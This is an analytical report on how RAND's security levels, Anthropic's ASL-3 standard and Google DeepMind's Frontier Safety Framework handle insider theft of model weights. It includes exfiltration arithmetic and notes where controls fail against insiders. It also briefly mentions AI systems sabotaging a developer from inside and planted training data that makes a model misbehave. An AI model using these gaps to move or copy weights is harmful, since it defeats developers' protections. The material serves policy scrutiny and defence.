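| SL5: maximum transfers out of an isolated network | 50 GB | 5 months |

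The examples for SL3 are inconsistent. The quotas for fifty accounts would together allow 600 GB a year, which is 60 percent of this model's size rather than 1 percent. These figures are illustrations, but a developer that limits each account without limiting the total could lose the model in five months instead of 25 years.

Fifty employees are unlikely to conspire for five months without anyone reporting it, but a remote hacker who takes over 50 accounts doesn't have to persuade anybody. The individual quota is therefore a much better defence against a lone insider than against a hacker who controls the login system. The limit on total output protects against the hacker.

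The calculation may also overestimate how much data a thief needs. Many frontier models consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It recommends assuming that the useful data is at most a tenth of the file's size. For the 1 TB model that means 100 GB, which would take one researcher about eight years to remove, or 50 accounts about two months. Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that weights can be compressed sixteenfold or more with little loss of performance, so the tenfold allowance may be too small.

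Output limits do little to protect small pieces of information. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly note that some research insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### SL4: hardware limits and government-style vetting

At SL4 the attackers include intelligence agencies, which can recruit staff and may have many zero-days. RAND no longer trusts software at the most critical points, so the developer must enforce the output limit physically, for example with cables that can carry only a small amount of data. The limit must cover every continuous connection out of the protected area. A bribed administrator or a hacker with a stolen administrator login can change a software setting, but neither can remotely increase the amount of data a cable can carry.

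Later work has built on this idea. Thiergart and colleagues keep physical bandwidth limits in case other protections fail. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme for moving from SL3 to SL4 by making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

Limiting network bandwidth doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so SL4 bans phones, laptops and USB sticks from the protected area. It also requires guards and digital systems to prevent any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval.

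Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. RAND intends this delay mainly to stop remote intruders who have taken over several employees' devices and could otherwise propose a malicious change and approve it from a second account overnight. The delay also helps against two colluding employees, since their colleagues have a day to notice the change and block it.

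Monitoring logs travel over a one-way link to a separate network, so the people who run the main systems can't delete records of what they did. SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which a protected part of a chip decrypts the weights and runs only code that the developer has checked and signed. The code may output the model's answer but never the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this, though the technology was immature in 2024. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the only graphics processor then supporting it did not include physical attacks in its threat model, so it wasn't designed to stop an insider who could get to the chip.

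The personnel measures at SL4 resemble those that protect government secrets. Everyone with access to the company's internal systems comes under a programme modelled on the National Insider Threat Policy, the US government's 2011 rules for organisations that handle classified data. Those with direct access to the weights face a stricter programme, modelled on the rules for US personnel who work with nuclear weapons. It would include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies, which a private company can't arrange alone.

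RAND also recommends occasional tests of employees' integrity. It concedes that nobody knows how well these tests predict behaviour, but says that some forms have deterred misconduct. RAND calls for thorough vetting of investors and others in positions of influence, and suggests following US government guidance on foreign ownership and control. This guards against an investor who pushes the company to share access.

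### SL5: no one works alone

At SL5, nobody may interact with the system unless other trusted staff are present. At SL3, by contrast, a colleague might approve a change from another office without knowing what else the person making it was doing. Supervised access gives a lone insider much less opportunity to act, but it depends on at least one of the others present being honest and paying attention.

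Senior executives and people who handle sensitive material receive counterintelligence support and physical protection, such as security guards. These measures make them harder to threaten and may help them recognise a recruiter, but have no effect on remote attacks that don't involve these people.

One of RAND's two options for storing the weights is a completely isolated network. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves it, even paper documents, and each storage device can hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. For the 1 TB model, that limit is 10 GB, so a thief would need to get 25 devices past the reviewers to remove the 250 GB version.

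The overall limit for the isolated network is 50 GB a month, the same amount 50 researchers could take out under the SL3 quotas. For a model of this size, the reviews provide most of the protection. The limit matters more for larger models. At 50 GB a month, removing the 4-bit version of a 10 TB model would take more than four years.

The other way is to keep the weights inside a special version of a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that normally protects encryption keys. The device would run the model and allow limited further training, but it could not output the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches because no individual or group, whether insiders or remote intruders, could access the weights except through a few predetermined functions. In 2024, however, RAND knew of no device that did this.

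SL5 also rules out any backup method for recovering lost keys. This prevents an attacker from bribing or tricking a support employee into recovering a key, but it also means that losing a key makes the data permanently inaccessible.

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with Nevo and his co-author Dan Lahav, reported that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place.

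### The dispute over access and productivity

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless developers cut the number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Each additional person with full access to the weights gives a recruiter another potential insider and a hacker another login to steal, but people need the weights for their work. Nevo, who favours giving fewer people full access, called this "a very painful tradeoff". He conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that AI companies do in some sense need hundreds of people to have it, including model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers.

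The caps at SL3 are a compromise. If the three groups didn't overlap, 170 people would have some form of special access, well above the low tens. But 100 could get only small amounts of data out, and 50 could work freely with the data only in a room they couldn't remove it from. It is therefore hard to judge insider risk from a headcount unless the developer also discloses what those people can do. A company with 100 people on a rate-limited server may be safer than one with 20 who can copy the weights to a disk.

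Some employees complained to RAND's interviewers about having to use only pre-approved code. A rate-limited server addresses that complaint but requires new tools. In Nevo's example, a researcher who wants a graph would normally receive an image, which uses up a lot of the data allowance. With better software, the server would send only the underlying numbers, and the researcher's own computer would draw the graph. Nevo argued that people can't meaningfully take in more than 100 bits per second. That is reasonable for a person reading results, but researchers also feed results into other programs, which can use far more.

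RAND reports a "heated debate" among the experts about output limits in general. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and could be introduced without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful. RAND doesn't give either side's reasoning, but a limit that suits research can be far too tight for a public service.

Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits of output a day, or 12.5 GB. If a 1 TB model served that traffic from one protected site, it would use up SL4's example allowance of 50 GB a year in four days. The developer could divide the traffic among about 90 separately limited sites, but an intruder who got into several of them could take a different part of the model from each. A higher limit would make dividing the traffic less necessary, but it would also let a thief take more data. Even so, the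 Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Anthropic's ASL-3 security includes bandwidth limits.

The experts disagreed more about the higher security levels, as they did about the stronger attackers. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they differed mostly over details. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to damage productivity, collaboration or company culture. The developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly cites "costs to innovation" as a reason not to recommend more security for one kind of dangerous model.

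The experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which ones improve security most. RAND therefore offers limited help to a developer that can't afford every insider measure and must choose between improving interfaces, giving fewer people access and screening people more often.

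## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the insiders it leaves out

RAND intended SL3 to withstand attacks by a company's own staff, including a senior researcher who already has access to sensitive systems. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard draws on RAND's work and covers many of the same attackers, but in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed it to exclude such researchers. The only employees it still covered were those without access to the systems that process model weights, and it excluded some of them too.

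The standard is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that Anthropic has revised several times since 2023. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level has a deployment standard, which guards against misuse of a model through Anthropic's services, and a security standard, which guards against theft.

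In 2025 a model needed ASL-3 security if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (the CBRN-3 threshold), or if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic (the AI R&D-4 threshold).

Anthropic had committed to delete a model's weights if the model needed ASL-3 security and the company couldn't provide it or an equivalent stopgap. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable. Each kind of attacker on the ASL-3 list therefore added to what Anthropic had to show before launching a model, so removing one made a launch easier.

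### From no exclusion to a broad one

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) said that ASL-3 security should make non-state attackers unlikely to steal model weights and states unable to steal them without significant expense. The policy gave hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies as examples of non-state attackers. It neither listed nor excluded employees, but several of its measures were aimed at them.

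Staff would work with the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and Anthropic would tell them that it was monitoring their activity. The insider threat programme would require multi-party controls and encourage staff to report risks. A dedicated red team, which attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses, would have ongoing access to designs and code and would test for insider threats. These measures closely resemble RAND's SL3 because Anthropic based its summary on the RAND report, then unpublished.

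Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, replacing most of the specific measures with general criteria so that it could change its safeguards as it learned more. The new version listed the attackers in and out of scope. Employees were in scope, but Anthropic promised in a footnote to have robust controls against "most insider risk" but not against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the footnote in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025.

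Anthropic moved the specific measures to a list of plans that it published alongside the 2024 rewrite and described as non-binding. It planned several levels of staff clearance, a structured insider threat programme, and research tools that gave no direct access to the weights. It also planned to have outside red teams simulate insider attacks and to use fake weights as traps. These plans were more detailed than the 2023 commitments, but Anthropic could drop any of them without amending its policy.

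The 2024 footnote excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, so the standard still covered a researcher who stole the weights out of anger or for money from a competitor.

Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic launched its Claude Opus 4 model under ASL-3. It excluded from ASL-3's scope any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic now promised robust controls only against "basic insider risk". It called the change a minor revision, although the footnote it amended had determined whether ASL-3 covered a rogue engineer.

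### What makes an insider "sophisticated"

The table lists which attackers are in and out of scope under version 2.2. An attack chain is a series of steps that leads to the target.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists | State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through novel attack chains or a compromised insider |
| Criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop novel attack chains using zero-days |
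| Terrorist organisations | Sophisticated insiders |
| Corporate espionage teams | State-compromised insiders |
| Employees, for basic insider risk | |
| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | |

Anthropic defines basic insider risk as the risk from someone who "does not have" permanent or temporary access to "systems that process model weights". Sophisticated insider risk comes from someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so an expert hacker in the sales department counts as a basic insider, and a research engineer counts as a sophisticated one even with no hacking experience.

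The definitions of basic and sophisticated risk overlap. An engineer who is allowed to request access but has none this week fits the first because they don't "have" access, and the second because they can request it. Anthropic presumably means to exclude such engineers, since otherwise the words about requesting access would have no effect.

Anthropic doesn't define "state-compromised insider". The term most naturally covers anyone a state has recruited, coerced or placed. On that reading, the exclusion applies even to someone who can't access the weights. Combining the two tests gives the following results.

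| Insider | No access to systems that process weights | Has access or can request it |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | In scope | Out of scope |
| Recruited or placed by criminals or a rival company | In scope | Insider out of scope, but the group behind them in scope |
| Recruited or placed by a state | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The policy has no rule for deciding whether the standard covers a theft in which a cybercrime group bribes an engineer with access. Anthropic promises to resist the group but not the engineer.

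If the same group steals the engineer's login instead, the attack is much more clearly in scope, because the engineer is a victim and the attackers are ordinary criminals. Anthropic must therefore be "highly protected" against a gang that misuses the engineer's account, but it doesn't have to show the same protection against the engineer.

Stopping outside hackers and stopping insiders are hard to separate, because hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. If a gang with full use of an engineer's account can't remove the weights, the engineer will usually find it difficult too. But Anthropic can also meet its promise by keeping the gang out of the account, for instance with hardware security keys, which don't stop the engineer. A developer that relied mostly on secure logins could therefore satisfy ASL-3 and still be highly vulnerable to theft by its own staff.

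Anthropic hasn't published the number of people the exclusion covers. That number depends on the phrase "systems that process model weights", which Anthropic doesn't define either. The phrase could mean only the servers where someone can open the weight files, or every machine on which a model runs. Under the second reading, the exclusion would cover a large share of the technical staff, because the company's researchers run models all day.

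### Controls that would still hinder an excluded insider

An insider whom the standard excludes still has to get past Anthropic's security. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls the company introduced for ASL-3. The company applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it hadn't established that the model crossed a threshold but couldn't rule it out.

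Anthropic planned these defences around six attack vectors: attacks on employees' devices, attacks through suppliers, physical attacks (including coercing employees to help), attacks on cloud systems, expanding limited access, and getting the data out. Expanding limited access fits the basic insider well, since it starts with someone who has legitimate access to something less sensitive. None of the first five vectors describes an engineer who uses only the access they already have, so the defences against getting data out matter most against that engineer.

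The most useful control against such an engineer is multi-party authorization, which Anthropic calls two-party control. Any employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* had recommended this design for all systems that develop or run frontier models, partly to reduce insider risk.

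A lone engineer would therefore need to deceive or recruit a colleague. Deception may not be hard, because an engineer who works on the model has plausible reasons to request access every week, and the approver sees only the stated reason. Anthropic also doesn't say that the second person watches what the engineer does after getting access to the weights, as RAND would require at SL5. The rule does prevent one person from stealing the weights on impulse without leaving a record, and it gives investigators the names of the requester and the approver.

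When a developer uses this control to replace permanent access with access on request, the people who had permanent access still count as sophisticated insiders, because the definition includes anyone who can request access. Anthropic's best control against insiders therefore applies almost entirely to people whom the standard doesn't require it to stop.

Limits on outgoing bandwidth also work against anyone, whatever their motive. Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights, and unusual traffic can trigger a block. In May 2025 it called these limits preliminary and experimental. It expected them to become low enough "over time" that even an attacker who had already compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove a model before anyone noticed. Anthropic gives no figures, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take,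 though they can for RAND's examples. Anthropic also said it might eventually keep weights on isolated networks.

Restricting which software may run does much less against insiders. Anthropic's laptops and other devices run only approved programs, which blocks simpler malware and may stop an outsider who sends an engineer an infected file. An engineer who wants to copy weights can probably do so with the approved tools they use for work, although the restriction makes it harder to install software that hides the copying.

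Rules on changing code are more relevant, because an insider might weaken a safeguard and then exploit the weakness. For code that handles weights or security, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, names teams responsible for critical parts, and has programmers sign each change cryptographically, which makes it hard to deny having written it. Anthropic also uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. An engineer who knows which files receive lighter review has an advantage over an outsider.

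The other controls also vary in how well they counter insiders. Central logs, automatic alerts and decoys could expose an employee who behaves strangely, though someone who knows the system may be able to behave normally until just before a theft. Guest management and layered office security mainly stop people without a badge.

Anthropic said it still had to resolve "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Every large company has these, usually because some important work can't be done under the normal rules. They are more useful to insiders than to hackers, because a hacker has to discover an exception that an engineer inside the company may have asked for.

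The excluded engineer still faces real obstacles, but since changing the footnote, Anthropic no longer has to show that its insider defences are good enough. Under the policy, Anthropic writes a report explaining why it meets the standard, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to accept it. From version 2.2 on, they could accept the report even if a single engineer could steal the model.

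### Whether Anthropic's reasons support the exclusion

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold. The weapons threshold is about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also says that the employees who might be capable of stealing a model are relatively few, so they don't significantly affect the risk. The research threshold is mainly about AI systems that sabotage the company from inside, which generally doesn't involve stolen weights.

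The argument about jailbreaks has some merit. Anyone with an account can copy a jailbreak from a web page, but running a stolen frontier model takes expensive hardware and some expertise. An employee who steals a model to sell it also has a reason to keep it scarce.

However, even if few people could steal the model, many could end up with it. One employee could post the weights online, and anyone with suitable hardware could then use them. Both leaks that RAND counted began with someone who had legitimate access. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak for all its users within days or weeks, but it can't recall stolen weights. Anthropic warned that stolen weights could give malicious users the "persistent and unfettered access" that its weapons scenarios depend on.

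A small number of employees can also pose a large combined risk, as Nevo's illustration with 50 trusted employees shows. Anthropic published no estimate of the chance of insider theft or of a lasting jailbreak, so readers cannot check its comparison of the two.

The reason for the research threshold is weaker because, of the dangers posed by a model that can do a junior researcher's job, it considers only sabotage inside Anthropic. A less careful developer could also steal the model and use thousands of copies to speed up its own work.

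ASL-3 also had to cover a wide range of models. The next research threshold, AI R&D-5, required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states. A model would reach that threshold if it could speed up AI progress enough to fit two years' worth, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic estimated this as roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. A model just below AI R&D-5 would be very valuable to a competitor, yet the policy would still have required only ASL-3, which excluded the threat from every engineer who could request access.

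Another reason Anthropic excluded states is that it expected its tests to confirm that a model at this level wouldn't meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm, since a government with weapons experts gains little from help designed for amateurs. This justifies excluding a state that recruits an insider and keeps the model to itself, but not a rogue engineer, who might pass the weights to the amateurs CBRN-3 is about.

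Critics on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, were also suspicious of the timing. They asked why Anthropic would lower the requirement a week before it applied unless it was about to miss it. That is a fair question, but other explanations are possible. Anthropic may have met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or it may have reviewed its threat models while preparing for the launch and concluded that the old footnote was too strict. Anthropic hasn't said what prompted the change, though it published the new wording, with its reasons, before the launch.

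Overall, excluding these insiders is defensible for a model that barely reaches the weapons threshold, if Anthropic is right that jailbreaks are the more likely route, but it is hard to defend for models that could do much of a research company's work.

### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres for customers. In late 2025 this led to a dispute over what Anthropic had promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that these companies could steal the weights and that Anthropic's policy required it to prevent this.

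Habryka's argument starts from the scope list, which includes corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those at cloud providers. The policy also requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard in a partner's data centre. If a senior executive at one of the three companies ordered a team to steal Claude's weights, the executive could have access logs altered or traffic rerouted so that the team gets a machine running the model without Anthropic knowing. A competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights from the machine's memory. If that is right, Anthropic isn't highly protected against corporate espionage.

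Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. He couldn't discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He counted people at a cloud provider as insiders if they had authorised access, citing CISA's definition, which isn't limited to employees. He argued that this is a natural category because people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and companies already have their own reasons to limit how many people have such access. He also doubted that cloud providers have teams that steal from customers with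 executives' approval. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought that security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

Habryka answered that nobody outside Anthropic read the word this way. He had asked five to fifteen people, many with some background in security, and they had assumed the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people. He thought it covered 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's reading. Karnofsky replied that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those at its partners, and that he didn't believe thousands of partner staff had authorised access.

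The exchange then exposed a second ambiguity, about who counts as a sophisticated insider. Version 2.2 refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which a data-centre technician arguably has without permission to read the weights. Karnofsky said he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Even after asking colleagues, he didn't know why the policy was worded as it was.

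His answer narrowed the exclusion and so revived the original complaint. If partner staff without authorised access aren't sophisticated insiders, the standard requires Anthropic to be highly protected against them. Karnofsky thought Anthropic was, and guessed that such staff would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but he wasn't certain and said the judgement wasn't his to make. Habryka thought many managers at a cloud provider could extract the weights.

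The policy's wording supports Habryka's view of who is an insider. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees" and deals with partners under a separate heading. Someone reading the policy without CISA's guide would conclude that insiders work for Anthropic. RAND's usage also supports his view. A commenter who searched its report found that its discussions of insider threats almost always mention only employees, although one passage gives employees merely as an example.

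The activation report offers a better argument for Anthropic, which is that the company requires partners to have equivalent security controls, including protections against insider threats, logs for auditors, and approval before anyone gets access. This treats a partner's staff as insiders whom the partner must defend against. But the requirement helps only if the partner's leaders want to enforce it, and Habryka's scenario begins with a leader who wants the opposite. RAND lists a similar problem, access that company leaders approve, as a separate attack vector.

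It is harder to judge whether the theft would work. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and the security company NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. This is good evidence that a dishonest administrator would fail, but weaker evidence that a team able to take the hardware apart would. Habryka noted that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what secure data centres would need, and that most of those requirements were not yet standard practice.

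Habryka thought an attempt was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6 percent. He didn't call Anthropic reckless, but he said a company shouldn't promise protection against corporate spies without saying that it excludes the three corporations with the best opportunity. He suggested that Anthropic name cloud providers as an exception, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

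The dispute matters for comparing frameworks because a technician's theft can count as either corporate espionage or insider risk, depending on the definition. Under ASL-3, Anthropic is responsible for preventing the theft only if it counts as corporate espionage.

### Security commitments since February 2026

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required safeguards for each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other developers adopt them too. According to Blockchain News, version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry.

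This change affects whether the excluded insiders will later be covered. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would improve its insider protections as it prepared for higher security levels, and it tied ASL-4 to specific thresholds. Readers could therefore expect a sufficiently capable model to bring engineers with access back into scope. Under the new structure, stronger security depends more on goals that Anthropic sets and revises. Anthropic justified the change partly by citing RAND's judgement that no developer could yet achieve SL5.

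Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for each release and also decides what counts as one. The criticism is fair, but version 2.2 had a similar weakness. Anthropic's own executives judged whether the company met ASL-3, and it could amend the standard shortly before applying it. The old policy did give outsiders a fixed text to check changes against, which is how they noticed the new footnote.

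The new policy has two companion documents. Risk Reports assess the danger from all of Anthropic's deployed models, along with the measures that reduce it. Anthropic published the first in February 2026, and it includes a section on notable security controls. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security and other safety work. Under one of these goals, according to Blockchain News, Anthropic plans to keep records of its AI development work and have AI analyse them for insider threats.

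Such monitoring could cover the insiders whom version 2.2 excluded, because engineers with legitimate access leave a record of their ordinary work, and a theft might stand out against it. Monitoring would be better at detecting theft than preventing it, so its value depends on catching an engineer before they get the weights out.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. According to Anthropic's summaries, the revisions clarified the threshold for AI research, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that oversees the company) power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and adjusted the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. None of the summaries mentions insiders.

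The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about current defences, but every full-time employee receives the complete version. Honest staff can therefore check whether the company is keeping its promises, and they can report violations of the policy anonymously. However, an employee whom attackers have recruited or placed in the company can also read the details withheld from the public.

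## Google DeepMind's security levels and the added insider measures of 2026

For 23 months, Google's framework didn't mention insider threats. Then, in April 2026, Google gave them as one of two reasons for raising the security it recommends for three of its five categories of dangerous model. Anthropic, by contrast, narrowed the range of insiders that its security standard covers.

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's policy for detecting severe risks from its most capable models and deciding how to respond. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the first version in May 2024. The policy is based on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To define a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. A model that reaches a CCL needs security measures against theft of its weights and deployment measures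 against misuse of the model while Google runs it.

### Google's own security scale

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a scale of five security levels. Google compared them with those in a RAND working paper that preceded RAND's full report.

| Level | Google's title | Who can still reach the weights | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Status quo | Anyone whom ordinary access controls allow | None given |
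| 1 | Controlled access | Fewer people, for the most valuable models | Level 3 |
| 2 | Lockdown of unilateral access | Only the core research team alone, with exceptions for business need | Levels 3 to 4 |
| 3 | High-trust developer environments | Developers with sole access, on hardened and closely logged workstations | Level 4 |
| 4 | Advanced protection | In general nobody, even with colleagues | Level 5 |

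Levels 2 to 4 depend largely on how much one employee can do alone, although Google never used the word "insider" here. Unilateral access means that a person can reach the weights without anyone else taking part. Level 2 removed this access for most staff but not for the core research team, who are probably the people best able to steal a model. Level 3 covered the staff who kept unilateral access. A tamper-resistant workstation is a strong defence against a hacker who has taken over a researcher's account, but it may do little more than keep a record if the researcher is the thief, depending on what it stops them from copying.

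Google did not assign any of these levels to a CCL, leaving that to future versions. It had described insider controls without saying which models would need them.

### RAND's levels, with no mention of insiders

Google DeepMind (2025) dropped this scale in version 2.0, published in February 2025, and recommended a RAND level for each CCL instead. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

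Google's old level 2 was roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3 or 4 and restricted unilateral access. The new level 2 was RAND's SL2, whose goal doesn't cover insiders. The framework therefore covered insiders only through the goals of SL3 and SL4, which applied only to models that could speed up or automate AI research. The change wasn't a straightforward weakening, because Google had never promised the old level 2 for any particular model.

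Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) added a CCL for harmful manipulation and assigned it level 2 as well. Google also listed the kinds of measures level 2 might include, such as access management, physical security, secure storage of models, and detection of suspicious activity. Several of these constrain employees, but none applies only to them.

The table shows how the recommendations changed. Its descriptions follow version 3.1. Version 2.0 used slightly different names and definitions, and also had a second cyber CCL, for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, at SL2.

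| CCL | What the model does | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyber | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same scale of harm | None | 2 | 2+ |
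| Accelerating AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | 4 | 4 |

### What Security Level 2+ adds

Google introduced Security Level 2+ in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026. RAND has no such level. Google defines it as SL2 plus measures that address insider threats and well-resourced outside attackers who don't work for a state. It gives these examples:

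- dedicated insider risk teams
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- a requirement to process untrusted inputs in sandboxes, which are isolated from other systems
- simulated attacks modelled on well-resourced adversaries, including advanced persistent threat groups (skilled hackers, often state-backed, who stay hidden in a network for long periods)
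- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour.

The first two are clearly about employees. Identity checks are most useful against placed insiders, including remote workers who apply under false names. An insider risk team could also catch someone recruited after passing the checks. The likelihood depends on what the team can monitor, which Google doesn't describe.

Reviews of training data guard against insiders who tamper with a model. An employee who couldn't steal a model might still add training examples that make it misbehave in certain situations. Output limits wouldn't stop this, because nothing leaves the company. In version 3.1, Google extended its security measures to cover unauthorised changes to the weights as well as theft.

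The other measures are mainly defences against outsiders. A simulated attack can test insider defences if the testers start with an employee's login, as RAND asks at SL3, but Google's example doesn't specify this. Google says its additional measures "may include" these examples, so a developer could leave any of them out and still claim to meet level 2+.

Google doesn't define "insider threat", even in the glossary it added to version 3.1. Level 2+ groups insiders with non-state outsiders, so it is unclear whether the level covers an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's 2025 policy explicitly excludes such an employee. Google's glossary also describes security measures as protection against "unauthorized actors". Taken literally, this would leave out an engineer whom Google has authorised to read the weights, but the stated purpose of level 2+ makes it unlikely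 that Google meant that.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the new level as especially valuable now that AI companies increasingly recognise insider threats as serious.

### Acting alone

None of the examples for level 2+ limits what one authorised person can do. Google mentions measures to prevent unilateral access only at level 3, alongside hardened infrastructure and measures against data exfiltration. These are also examples of what the level "may include".

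RAND's SL3 combines staff screening with restrictions on staff access to weights. Google's examples for level 2+ are mostly screening measures. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, the full model development team can access the weights. A developer could therefore follow that benchmark, adopt every example Google gives, and still employ dozens of engineers who could each copy a model alone.

Nevo's illustration of 50 employees, each with a 2 percent chance of being willing to steal the weights, can be extended to compare better vetting with a two-person rule. Suppose better vetting halves each person's chance to 1 percent. The chance that at least one employee is willing, and could act alone, falls from about 64 percent to about 39 percent. If the developer instead keeps the same vetting but requires two people for any access, the chance that at least two employees are willing is about 26 percent.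 The figures are invented and treat employees as independent, but they suggest that a two-person rule can reduce the risk more than a large improvement in vetting.

Google may well have such a rule. It says its overall security may often exceed the recommended levels, and it described a lockdown of unilateral access in 2024. But the framework doesn't recommend such a rule for a model that could help amateurs build weapons. Anthropic, by contrast, introduced two-party control for a model it thought might reach a similar threshold.

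Level 3 may also take effect too late. In version 2.0, the CCL for accelerating research applied to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. Since version 3.0, it has applied only to a model that "has been used" this way. A newly trained model could be capable of this, and its weights worth stealing, before anyone has used it for research.

Google partly addresses this with alert thresholds, which it sets slightly below each CCL to give itself time to prepare. It says that, "where appropriate", it applies protections before a model reaches a CCL.

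### RAND's goals without its benchmarks

Since version 2.0, Google has said that it uses RAND's security goals and principles rather than its benchmarks, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 support this by quoting RAND's caveat about the benchmarks. This is reasonable for a company that designs its own AI chips and may be able to protect weights in ways that RAND's list doesn't cover.

Level 2+ is hard to interpret because the attackers that Google adds to SL2, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, closely match the two halves of OC3, the tier that SL3 is meant to stop. Judged only by the attackers Google names, level 2+ looks much like level 3.

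The difference could be reliability. A system at RAND's SL3 should be likely to stop these attackers, whereas Google says only that its extra measures are designed to address the risks these attackers pose. The difference could also lie in the measures, since restrictions on unilateral access appear only at level 3. In that case, Google separates its levels by lists of measures, even though it declined to adopt RAND's much more detailed lists.

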